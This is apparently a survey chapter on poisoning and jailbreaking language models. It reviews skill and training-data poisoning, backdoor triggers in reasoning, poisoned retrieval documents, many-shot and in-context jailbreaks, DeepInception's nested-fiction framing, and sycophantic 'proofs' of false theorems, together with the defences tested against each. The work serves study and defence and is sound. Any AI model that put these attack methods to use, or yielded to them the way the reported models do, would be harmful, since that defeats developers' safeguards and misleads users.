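A system that learns only from successful tasks may still pick up unwanted behaviour, even though sabotaged work would fail its checks. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) first tried two earlier attacks that put the unwanted behaviour openly into the records. In 36 attempts, the agents' own skill-building process rejected the behaviour 24 times, kept part of it nine times and kept all of it three times.

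Their own attack uses only records of tasks that the agent did correctly. It relies on habits that give the right result in some cases and the wrong one in others:

- In language inference, the agent must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The habit is to answer yes when the second sentence appears word for word inside the first. This works for "The judge laughed and the clerk left", which does imply "the clerk left", but not for "The judge near the clerk left".
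- In paraphrase detection, the habit is to compare which words two sentences use. It treats "flights from Paris to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Paris" as equivalent.
- In code for pandas, a Python library for handling tables, the habit is to renumber the rows of the result. This spoils the output if the original row labels were supposed to stay.

The attacker selects up to 15 successful records, from several kinds of task, in which the habit affected the result. They can attach notes attributing the success to the habit, but can't change the work, the output or the result of any check. The resulting skill then tends to include the habit as general advice, without specifying when it works.

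Zhang and colleagues tested two systems for building skills, AutoSkill and Trace2Skill. The table compares accuracy when the skills were learned from ordinary records and when they were learned from records the attacker selected.

| Skill system and model | Language inference | Paraphrase | pandas code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSkill, DeepSeek V4-Flash | 94.0% → 24.0% | 80.0% → 57.6% | 53.6% → 44.1% |
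| Trace2Skill, DeepSeek V4-Flash | 92.0% → 13.0% | 78.6% → 3.8% | 53.6% → 36.0% |
| AutoSkill, GPT-5.5 | 84.0% → 62.0% | 84.8% → 34.3% | 70.2% → 52.0% |
| Trace2Skill, GPT-5.5 | 69.0% → 60.0% | 88.1% → 68.6% | 63.1% → 48.8% |

The habit gives the wrong answer on every inference question used, so the 13% is accuracy on trick questions, not on language inference in general. Zhang and colleagues also report a stricter attack success rate, which counts a question only if the agent answered it correctly without the attack, answered it wrongly under attack, and showed signs of the habit. By that measure, the attack succeeded on 18% to 96% of questions with DeepSeek V4-Flash and 17% to 52% with GPT-5.5.

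Much of the effect depended on the notes. With AutoSkill and DeepSeek V4-Flash, leaving them out raised accuracy on language inference from 24% to 96%, so a system that ignored outsiders' comments on its records would apparently have avoided the damage on that task. On pandas code, though, accuracy rose only from 44.1% to 45.2%, so most of the harm there came from the attacker's choice of records.

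### Poisoned reasoning in prompts and in training data

Demonstrations can include worked reasoning as well as an answer, and an attacker can plant a false step in that reasoning. BadChain, an attack from 2024, ties the false step to a trigger, a phrase that the attacker later puts in the question. For example, the reasoning in a demonstration might multiply three bags by four apples to get 12, then add 10 because the question contains the trigger. An attack that has no effect until a trigger appears is called a backdoor.

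In tests by Ren and colleagues on school arithmetic problems, LLaMA-3-8B reproduced the false step in 98% of its answers and reached the attacker's intended result in 69%. LLaMA-2-7B reproduced the step in 86% but reached the intended result in only 8%. Many models can evidently copy a step without correctly calculating the result that follows from it.

Deleting a poisoned demonstration ends the attack, but poisoned training data changes the model's weights. Its effect remains when the prompt is clean, and the developer may have to retrain the model to remove it. The attacker's access also differs. In *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026), the attacker uploads a dataset of worked reasoning to a public site and waits for developers to train on it. One popular dataset of this kind had about 76,000 downloads a month.

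Chaudhari and colleagues changed only the reasoning in the training data, leaving the questions and final answers correct. This affected the model's answers on subjects that weren't in the poisoned data. For example, altered reasoning about organic chemistry could make a model recommend a particular product when someone asked about online privacy. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on its target tasks in models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Scores on standard reasoning tests rose by 10% to 15%, which would encourage developers to use the data.

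A poisoned skill persists after the conversation that produced it ends, as the effects of poisoned training do, but it is ordinary text that an operator can read and delete.

The effect of clean examples is also less predictable in training than in a prompt. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) kept 600 poisoned training examples fixed and varied the number of clean ones. With up to 1,000 clean examples, the models showed a planted persona at most 8.3% of the time on average. With 20,000, the figure was 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma-3-4B. But the persona almost never appeared when the clean data consisted of general instructions. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which studied a different attack, found that clean data can weaken the poison if the defender has enough trusted data.

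### Checking where an example came from

The most direct defence is to record who supplied each example and admit only those from trusted sources. This provenance check doesn't depend on wording, so it excludes even well-written falsehoods from unknown sources. It doesn't stop mistakes from a trusted source or false examples from a trusted account that an attacker has taken over. In the SkillPoison experiments every record was authentic, so a useful check would also have to cover who selected the records and who wrote the notes.

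It is hard to say how well provenance checks work in practice. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tested ten defences for document stores, including one that adjusted its decisions based on each source's trust level. Most published attacks don't specify a source, so Kumar and Sahaym had to assign the sources themselves. These assigned sources alone perfectly separated poisoned from clean documents. They rightly refuse to treat this as evidence that the method detects attacks. For the same reason, their experiment can't show how much accuracy a real system would lose by excluding honest but unfamiliar sources.

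### Filters for odd wording

Many filters use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. A document full of typos or random words has high perplexity, and a filter can remove any document above a set limit.

Perplexity filtering works against clumsy attacks. Zhou and colleagues found that misspellings like advICL's raised a prompt's perplexity well above normal, while their own suffixes barely changed it. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) reports a similar difference among attacks that make a RAG system refuse to answer. Two older attacks produced documents whose perplexity clearly stood out, but documents written as natural narratives overlapped with clean ones in perplexity.

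Kumar and Sahaym show how much a filter's score can depend on how researchers build the test. PoisonedRAG's code puts the target question at the start of every false passage. Kumar and Sahaym tested filters on these passages, then deleted the question and tested again. The search still retrieved 93% of the passages without the question, so the attack remained usable. The results below are for Natural Questions.

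| Filter | Poisoned documents missed, with → without the question | Clean documents removed, with → without the question |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limit | 100% → 100% | 0.5% → 0.5% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% → 76.3% | 6.5% → 6.1% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% → 17.2% | 2.5% → 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% → 7.0% | 14.9% → 15.3% |

RAGuard checks for differences in perplexity within a document and for the document's similarity to the question, so it had relied heavily on the copied question to detect poisoned documents. RAGDefender and TrustRAG, which look for clusters of similar documents, held up better. But this attack planted five documents per question, and a single document like RIPRAG's would presumably be harder to detect by clustering.

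TrustRAG had a low miss rate, but it also removed about 15% of the clean documents here and 66.5% in a collection of financial documents. Adding meaningless filler to poisoned medical documents so that they reached normal length raised its miss rate from 0% to 82.7%. Kumar and Sahaym used only 40 test questions per collection, so small differences between filters mean little, but these changes are large. Of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed, 12 did not report how many clean documents the filter removed.

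An attacker who can find out which documents a filter accepts can get even more poisoned ones past it. Kumar and Sahaym trained a filter and let an attacker query it up to 500 times per document. The attacker got 97.7% of the poisoned documents through.

ONION, a common filter for demonstrations, deletes individual words that raise perplexity. Ren and colleagues found that it reduced the success of backdoor attacks by only 3.5 percentage points on average. For example, when GPT-NeoX-20B sorted film reviews, ONION lowered clean accuracy from 90.0% to 87.1% but left the attack success rate at about 98%. When Zhou and colleagues tested ONION against their suffixes, it restored 78% of the accuracy that Vicuna-7B had lost on negative reviews, but none of what LLaMA-3.1-8B had lost.

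*From Theory to Practice* (2025) tested a filter that checks for unusual patterns in the numerical representations of examples. The task was to label the sentiment of social media posts about health. Accuracy was 33.4% with clean examples, 36.9% with poisoned ones and about 46.7% after filtering. The model did slightly better with poisoned examples than with clean ones, so it wasn't doing the task well enough to test a defence, though the paper counts the result as a success.

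Filtering can also cause errors. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without a defence. They found that some defences led the system to give the attacker's answer where it hadn't done so without the defence. Suppose a defence prevents 30 such answers in 100 questions but introduces 10 new ones. The attack success rate falls by 20 percentage points, but this net figure doesn't show that the defence made 10 answers worse.

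### Adding clean demonstrations

Clean demonstrations can compete with poisoned ones instead of replacing them. Ren and colleagues treat the model as weighing two readings of the prompt, the real task and the attacker's rule. If $R$ is the weight of the real task divided by the weight of the attacker's rule, then under their assumptions

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) \le \frac{1}{1+R}$$

Each clean example multiplies $R$ by some factor, usually above 1. Suppose $R$ starts at 0.25, which gives a limit of 80%, and each clean example multiplies $R$ by 1.5. Six clean examples then raise $R$ to about 2.85 and lower the limit to 26%.

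The ICLShield defence adds examples to the prompt, half chosen for their similarity to the suspect demonstrations and half because the model labels them correctly with high confidence. Randomly chosen examples also helped, but less. In tests, the benefit levelled off after about six examples.

| Model and task | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, film reviews | 47.6% → 17.2% | 94.7% → 94.4% |
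| OPT-66B, film reviews | 100.0% → 76.4% | 87.6% → 68.6% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, news topics | 20.4% → 9.3% | 69.1% → 51.9% |
| GPT-4o, film reviews | 7.2% → 3.9% | 98.4% → 98.3% |
| GPT-4o, news topics | 11.8% → 2.3% | 89.5% → 88.9% |

The defence barely reduced GPT-4o's clean accuracy, but the attack had hardly worked on that model anyway. Ren and colleagues couldn't see GPT-4o's probabilities, so they chose the examples using an open model and reused them on GPT-4o. On some older models, the defence lowered clean accuracy by 17 to 19 points, which may be worse than the attack if attacks are rare.

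The formula also leaves out the order of the demonstrations, which can determine whether the defence works. When Zhou and colleagues put clean demonstrations before the altered ones, Vicuna-7B regained 81% of the accuracy it had lost on negative film reviews. It regained none when the clean demonstrations came after the altered ones. Order made little difference for LLaMA-3.1-8B, so a developer would have to test the order for each model.

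All of this requires some examples that the attacker hasn't tampered with. A developer with plenty of trusted examples could drop the suspect ones, so the defence is most useful when trusted examples are scarce or nobody knows which examples are suspect.

### Splitting the examples and taking a vote

A poisoned example can affect an answer only if it is in the prompt. The voting defence therefore divides the examples into separate groups, asks the model the same question once with each group, and takes the most common answer.

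Suppose a developer has 18 labelled film reviews and divides them into nine groups of two. The new review is positive, but an attacker has poisoned two groups, and both now produce "negative". If six of the seven clean groups produce "positive", the vote is six to three and the answer is right. Five correct clean groups would still be enough, with a vote of five to four.

The developer doesn't know which groups are poisoned, however, and sees only a vote of six to three. Perhaps the two poisoned groups voted "positive", and without the attack the result would have been five to four for "negative". Each poisoned group can take one vote from one label and give it to another, which changes the lead by two. If the attacker can reach at most $k$ groups, the poison can't have changed the winner when

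$$v_1 - v_2 > 2k$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the votes for the winning label and the runner-up. With two poisoned groups the lead must be more than four, so with two labels and nine groups the vote must be at least seven to two. If the attacker can reach five groups, even a unanimous vote guarantees nothing.

The guarantee is only that the answer matches the one the clean examples would have produced, which may still be wrong. It also requires the model to always give the same answer to the same prompt, which some commercial APIs no longer let callers ensure. The rule for forming groups must also keep clean examples in the same groups when a new example is added.

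Voting takes nine calls instead of one, and each call includes fewer examples. In the advICL experiments, LLaMA-7B was far less accurate on film reviews with one clean demonstration than with eight, so splitting eight examples into eight groups would make each call much less accurate. The vote would make up some of the loss, but less if the calls tended to produce the same errors.

Xiang and colleagues adapted the idea to RAG in RobustRAG. Written answers rarely match word for word, so one version counts keywords across the separate answers and has the model write a final answer from the common keywords. On a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker put in the poisoned passages. Their tests mostly allowed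 one poisoned passage in ten. No such guarantee is possible if the malicious passages outnumber the useful ones.

Lv and colleagues tested RobustRAG against their own attack. A single poisoned document could never succeed, because a keyword had to appear in more answers than one document could influence. They therefore planted three, exactly enough to reach the threshold, and the attack succeeded on 14% to 36% of questions. RobustRAG still performed best of the three defences they tried, even though the others faced only one poisoned document. They didn't report accuracy without an attack for any of the defences, so the best guide to how much accuracy RobustRAG loses in that case is still the 2024 figures from Xiang and colleagues, which come from older models such as GPT-3.5.

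The same approach works on training data. A developer divides the data into parts, trains a model on each part and combines the models' outputs. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports that this cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

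## Can example dialogues weaken a model's refusals?

Examples in a prompt can affect whether a model answers a request, as well as which answer it gives. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, put invented dialogues in front of requests that a model would normally refuse. When the assistant in the dialogues complied with harmful requests, the model complied more often. When the assistant in the dialogues refused, the model refused more often. (This is a different group from the Wei and colleagues who studied flipped labels.)

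The first method is called In-Context Attack and the second In-Context Defence. Both put a series of request-and-reply pairs before the real request. The pairs needn't be about the same subject as it, so an attacker can reuse one set for many requests, and a developer can put the same one or two refusals in front of every conversation.

### Why a few examples might be enough

Wei and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of two sources of replies, a harmful one and a safe one:

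$$P = \lambda P_H + (1-\lambda)P_S$$

Safety training makes the harmful source's weight, $\lambda$, small but not zero. Suppose each example of compliance is at least $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely under $P_H$ as under $P_S$. By Bayes' rule, $k$ examples then change the odds between the two sources to at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,e^{k\Delta}$$

The theorem in the paper gives a number of examples that is enough to bring the expected harmfulness of the reply within $\varepsilon$ of the harmful source's:

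$$k \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

For examples of refusal, $1-\lambda$ replaces $\lambda$. Take $\Delta = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a well-trained model with $\lambda = 0.001$. Ten examples of compliance are enough to make the model harmful, and three examples of refusal are enough to make it safe. If $\lambda$ is cut to a tenth, the attacker needs only three more examples, 13 instead of 10.

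The theory assumes that examples only shift weight between two sources and never change what either source would generate. The experiments also don't estimate $\lambda$ or $\Delta$ for a real model, so the theory explains why few examples might suffice but doesn't predict how many are needed.

### What the attack and the defence achieved

This table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests. A blank means the examples didn't fit in the prompt.

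| Examples of compliance | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | | | | 81% |

GPT-4's jump between five and ten examples fits the theory, in which each example multiplies the odds but the rate changes little until the odds are close to even. Qwen's rate levels off at about half, which a single mixture for all requests doesn't explain. On HarmBench, another set of requests, 20 examples raised GPT-4's rate from 11% to 65%.

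Wei and colleagues' defence was to put two refusals in the prompt. They tested this defence against PAIR and against GCG, which uses gradients to find a string of tokens to add to the request.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG string built on other models | 60% → 4% | 21% → 0% | 35% → 21% | 1% → 0% |
| PAIR | 59% → 48% | 26% → 2% | 43% → 12% | 20% → 2% |
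| GCG string built against the defended model | 95% → 75% | 38% → 20% | 63% → 24% | |

The last row shows an adaptive attacker, who knows about the refusals and designs the string to overcome them. The defence still helped against this attacker, but three-quarters of attacks on Vicuna succeeded. A larger number of opposing examples also often overcame the refusals. With ten examples of compliance after the two refusals, the attack on Vicuna still succeeded 56% of the time, down from 87%.

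Wei and colleagues conclude that the defence doesn't harm ordinary use. With two refusals in the prompt, GPT-4's average on GLUE, a set of language tasks, rose from 88.1 to 89.4, and Vicuna's fell from 70.3 to 69.8. Scores on MT-Bench, which grades chat replies, also changed little. But neither benchmark tests harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program. Those seem to be the ordinary requests that a model is most likely to refuse after seeing examples of refusal.

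Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested innocent and unsafe requests on six open models. On innocent requests, they found that in-context defences usually balanced safety and usefulness better than very cautious methods in which the model examines the request first. On unsafe requests sent without any attack, the in-context defence lowered the share that three models answered but raised it on the other three. The largest rise was on Mistral-7B, from 28% to 35%.

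### Hundreds of examples

In 2023 the longest prompts that public models could accept grew from about 4,000 tokens to millions, leaving room for far more than 20 examples. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere (2024) put up to 256 invented exchanges in one prompt. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0's refusals, while 256 consistently overcame them. On yes/no questions about malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B give the undesirable answers. The attacker needed API access to insert the invented replies.

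Anil and colleagues found that the effect followed a power law. For $n$ examples,

$$-\log P(\text{harmful reply}) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

averaged over many requests. The left side is large when the reply is unlikely and zero when it is certain. With invented values of $C = 4$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, the formula gives:

| Examples | Negative log probability | Probability of the reply |
|---|---|---|
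| 1 | 4 | 2% |
| 4 | 2 | 14% |
| 16 | 1 | 37% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 78% |

Each fourfold increase in examples halves the value in the middle column. These points form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. $C$ sets the line's height (its intercept), and $\alpha$ sets its slope. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes, so they learned faster from the examples.

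The distinction matters for judging defences. If training doubles $C$ to 8, the attacker needs 64 examples instead of 16 to reach 37%, but can still get there with a longer prompt. Only a flatter slope or a higher $K$ would stop longer prompts from working. Anil and colleagues tried several mitigations:

- Ordinary safety training, both by imitation of good replies and by reinforcement learning, raised the intercept and left the slope roughly unchanged.
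- Training on attacks of up to ten examples, paired with harmless replies, did the same.
- Refusals placed at the start of the prompt, as in Wei and colleagues' defence, lowered the success of a 205-example attack from 61% to 54%.
- Warnings placed before and after the attacker's text lowered it from 61% to 2%. Anil and colleagues did not measure what the warnings did to ordinary use.

A limit on prompt length would also work, at the cost of making the model less useful.

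### Later measurements

All the models in that study are now several generations old. *PANDAS* (2025) tested newer open models of about 8 billion weights and found that adding examples didn't consistently make attacks more successful. The models' developers may have trained them against long attacks of a particular length, or models this small may handle long prompts poorly.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, examined how Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B internally represent harmful requests. With one example of compliance in the prompt, the representation of a harmful request resembled those of other harmful requests. It moved steadily away from them with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and with 16 it lay among those of harmless requests. The researchers argue that the examples act like a temporary round of training on harmful data.

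Their defence adds one refusal after the user's request instead of before it, and they report that it greatly reduced attack success on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two open models. They explain that the refusal pulls the request's representation back. That can't be literally right, because in models of this type later text never alters the representation of earlier text. The refusal presumably works by changing how the model begins its reply.

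Prompt length alone may explain part of the many-shot effect. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), safety instructions at the start of a prompt worked well when the prompt was short, but protected the model less as padding made it longer. Eventually the model did worse than with no instructions. Measuring the effect of the examples themselves would therefore require comparing them with harmless dialogues of the same length.

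### From narrow bad examples to wider misconduct

Researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could make it misbehave on unrelated questions, a result known as emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues then reported the same effect from examples in a prompt. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether this came from the bad content or from the way the prompt presented it.

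Liu and colleagues took eight pieces of reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports. One version of the prompt presented them as the assistant's earlier replies and left a space for the next reply. The other presented the same text as excerpts from documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 64 questions, 35 of which had nothing to do with money, danger, health or crime. The researchers repeated this with ten separate sets of advice. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers, and its scores agreed closely with those of people who checked 320 of the answers.

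| Advice and questions | Misaligned answers, advice as earlier replies | Misaligned answers, advice as documents |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, all 64 | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Finance, 35 unrelated | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Sports, all 64 | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Sports, 35 unrelated | 31.4% | 1.4% |

One question came from somebody who felt isolated after moving abroad. Gemini's answer was to cut off all contact with friends and family back home when the advice was presented as earlier replies, but to learn a few phrases and meet people gradually when it was presented as documents.

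The documents led to misaligned answers when the prompt included an instruction to continue in their style. With the finance advice, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68%. The same instruction had no such effect with sensible advice of matching length, so both the bad content and the instruction were necessary. This is somewhat reassuring about poisoned document stores, since a bad passage presented as evidence seems much less likely to change a model's general conduct.

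The effect varied greatly between models. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after the finance examples. Kimi K2.5 showed almost no effect from the finance examples and a small one (6.2%) from examples that stated false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect, but Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers per condition from these three, too few to rule out an effect as small as Kimi's. A system message telling Gemini to treat the examples as untrusted evidence reduced misaligned answers from 40–56% to zero in all four main tests. Those attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to the message might do better.

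Anil and colleagues had found less transfer from narrow examples. When all their examples of compliance concerned discrimination, Claude 2.0 still refused requests involving deception, though examples from many subjects overcame its refusals. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) suggests, within the two-source theory, that this is because similar examples repeat much of the same evidence. The two experiments also differed in that Anil and colleagues tested whether the model refused harmful requests, while Liu and colleagues mostly tested whether it answered innocent questions sensibly. Safety training may guard more heavily against harmful requests.

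### Is this the same effect as in ordinary classification?

In the film-review attacks, flipped labels taught the model a wrong answer. In these dialogues, the choice to comply or refuse serves as the label, and there is good evidence that models learn it in much the same way. Anil and colleagues also found power laws on harmless tasks, including trivia and logic questions. They inferred that harmful and harmless examples probably work through related mechanisms, and worried that blocking one would damage the other.

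In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. They fitted a formula that separates how likely a behaviour is initially from how quickly examples make it more likely. Training had made harmful behaviour less likely initially, but it still emerged with enough examples. The formula fitted real models about as well as the power law did, so the fit doesn't show that models reason as it assumes. In small models trained on artificial data, one method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, changed more than the initial likelihood.

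Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) give the best evidence that safety training can change how a model learns from examples in its prompt, in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended in a refusal or a polite reply. When the prompt contained 48 examples of an assistant insulting users, only 4% of the model's replies were acceptable before this training, and all of them were afterwards. On three of the four test sets, adding examples no longer made the bad reply more likely, so the training had flattened the slope and not just shifted the intercept.

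The model learned an artificial number task from examples as well as it had before, and it refused fewer harmless requests. But in long ordinary conversations, two AI judges preferred the original model's replies.

Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where Anil and colleagues had failed because their training included attacks with imitation speaker labels. The length of the training attacks may matter more. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to ten examples and tested with up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery tested no attacks longer than those they trained on. Their model may have learned to resist attacks of familiar lengths but not longer ones.

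Liu and colleagues' results also depart from the power law. About 40% of Gemini's coherent answers were misaligned when the prompt contained two to eight finance examples, but only 8% were with 64 examples, because the model refused more often. This test used a single set of examples, so their content may have caused part of the decline. But safety training would explain why a model starts refusing when it sees more of the same pattern, while ordinary in-context learning would not.

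## How does misleading framing induce an answer the model would otherwise withhold?

Induced attacks work without examples by changing what the task appears to be. The attacker puts the request inside a false premise, a role or a story, and the model explains the premise, plays the role or continues the story instead of answering the plain question. It may then give a wrong answer or one it should have withheld.

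### Misleading hints

In an example from *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), apples cost $2 each, and Maria buys five on Monday and three on Tuesday. The prompt asks how much she spent and hints that the answer is 19. GPT-5.1 calculated the correct total of $16, but the hint led it to guess that the other $3 was a bag fee of $1.50 per visit, which the problem didn't mention, and to answer 19.

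A weaker model may resist such hints only because it can't construct reasoning that leads to them. GPT-3.5 adopted the wrong hint on 24% to 32% of easier problems but on none of the hardest ones, where it failed at the arithmetic and gave some other wrong answer. A low rate of hint-following is therefore reassuring only if the model can do the task.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) measured the effect on multiple-choice questions, using hints attributed to a professor, a friend or a dog. On average, a hint added a roughly constant amount, $\delta$, to the log-odds of the hinted answer:

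$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} \approx \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \delta$$

Here $p$ is the answer's probability without the hint and $p'$ its probability with it. If $\delta$ is 2, a wrong answer that starts at 30% rises to 76% and becomes the model's choice, but one that starts at 0.1% rises only to 0.7%. The same hint can therefore change answers the model was unsure of without changing the others. In tests on three families of open models, the shift persisted when the prompt included a statement that the source was inaccurate or a warning not to trust it.

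Larger models usually resist unsupported false claims. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), false expert claims inserted into math problems lowered accuracy by 3% on average, but by 17% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Check My Work?* (2025) simulated a student suggesting a wrong answer, which lowered GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy by up to 15% but had much less effect on the full-size models.

A hint with reasoning is harder to resist. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) paired wrong answers to probability exercises with three kinds of justification. The most damaging was a mistaken solution that another model had produced. DeepSeek V3.2, which *Fragile Thoughts* found good at rejecting false expert claims, was highly vulnerable to these solutions. The two studies used different problems, but the contrast suggests that tests using false claims without reasoning understate the risk.

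The model's written reasoning may not show that a hint influenced its answer. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), simple correct hints improved accuracy, yet models often acknowledged them in fewer than 10% of cases.

### False premises

A question can also take a falsehood for granted. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on users' own devices with 110 false-premise questions, such as questions about things that don't exist. The model invented an answer to 69.1% of them, while comparable Gemma and Llama models did so for about 26% and 13%. The on-device model refused only 0.7% of answerable questions.

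Whether a falsehood in the prompt misleads a model depends heavily on how it is worded. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) gave Minerva-7B false versions of 25 facts, each framed in five ways. The model answered wrongly on 18 of the 25 when the prompt presupposed the falsehood, but on only three when the prompt stated it as a premise. This is roughly the difference between asking which river runs past the Eiffel Tower in Rome and first stating that the tower is in Rome. In 25 of the 29 errors across all five framings, the true answer was readable in the model's internal activity, so the model seems to have had the fact available when it gave the false answer.

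*MultiHoax* (2025) reports that newer models handle the older test questions easily, so it uses false premises that take several steps of reasoning to detect. Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, reports results from BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. The share of questions that models clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91%, GPT-5.4 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, but the gap looks too large for that alone to explain it.

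Extra reasoning often made models worse at rejecting nonsense. Arena suggests that training for reasoning rewards a model for solving whatever problem it receives, so a model that reasons for longer gives a more elaborate answer without examining the question more closely.

### Proofs of false theorems

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered 501 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible but false statements and asked models to prove them. GPT-5 produced a "proof" 28.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 33.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 70.1%.

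Models accepted false statements more often when the mathematics was hard for them. On proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 20.8% of the false versions when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it couldn't. This fits the constant shift in log-odds, since a model that can't solve the original has little evidence against the false version.

Petrov and colleagues call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that the model goes along with the user's mistaken belief. To check that the models didn't simply believe the false statements, they asked Qwen3-4B to prove the opposite of each one, and it tried 97.7% of the time. This shows that the model argues whichever side it is told to, but a model with no view either way would do the same, so the result doesn't show that Qwen3-4B knew the statements were false.

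The newest models do much better on a similar test. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) built BrokenArXiv from claims that recent research papers had refuted. On the August 2026 set, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, sometimes did. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because models taking BrokenArXiv are asked to *try* to prove the claim, which makes it easier to report failure, and they have software for checking calculations.

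### DeepInception

*DeepInception* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses fiction as the framing. The attacker asks the model for a story whose characters create stories of their own, several layers deep, and puts a request the model would normally refuse inside the fiction. The attack needs only text access, and the same framing works for many requests.

A harmless parallel is a request for next Saturday's winning lottery numbers. A model should reply that nobody can know them. If the user instead asks for a story about a fortune-teller who announces the numbers, the model will probably write the scene. Once the fortune-teller starts to speak, six numbers are the natural continuation of the text.

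Li and colleagues express this as a product of two probabilities. Let $X$ be the plain request, $X'$ the framing, $H$ the withheld answer and $H'$ the intermediate text that the framing elicits first. Then

$$P(H, H' \mid X, X') = P(H' \mid X, X') \times P(H \mid H', X, X')$$

Misleading framing can replace one unlikely step with two likely ones. Suppose the plain request for lottery numbers succeeds 1% of the time. With the framing, the model writes the opening scene 95% of the time and, having written it, supplies numbers 90% of the time. The framed request therefore succeeds about 86% of the time.

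This equation is a rule of probability that holds for any text. It describes how framing could work, but doesn't explain why the second factor should be large. Li and colleagues tested that factor by taking harmful answers from another model and measuring how well Llama-2 predicted them after the text that each attack elicited. Perplexity was lower after DeepInception's stories than after a plain request or PAP, an attack based on persuasion. That supports the argument, but the shared subject could also explain the result, since text about a subject makes more text about it easier to predict. A better control would be a story on the same subject whose characters refuse to help.

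### How well DeepInception worked

A GPT-4 judge scored how harmful the replies were, and Li and colleagues turned the scores into percentages, which are not success rates. The judge's scale appears to start at 1 out of 5, so even a complete refusal would score 20%.

DeepInception's strength depended heavily on the choice of requests. On AdvBench, it scored about 42% on GPT-4, 46% on GPT-4o and 71% on Vicuna, while PAIR scored 20%, 34% and 49% on the same models. On a second set of requests, DeepInception scored between 21.6% and 22.8% on all five models tested, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, barely above the score for a refusal. Those scores rose to between 31% and 70% only when an attacker model asked follow-up questions.

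The stories may also be less useful than the scores imply. For example, OpenAI's o1 model answered a fairly mild request about cutting down a stop sign with a plan for a robotic arm and a "nanotechnology-enhanced blade". The plan has the form of an answer but little practical value. OpenAI's automatic filter rated 100% of GPT-4's replies safe, and another filter, LlamaGuard, rated 97% safe. Either the filters missed harmful content because it was in a story, or the judge overrated the replies.

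### The comparison with Milgram

Li and colleagues drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that, and 65% were willing to give shocks they had reason to think were dangerous. In the analogy, the attacker corresponds to the experimenter, the model to the volunteer, and the story's content to the person receiving the shocks.

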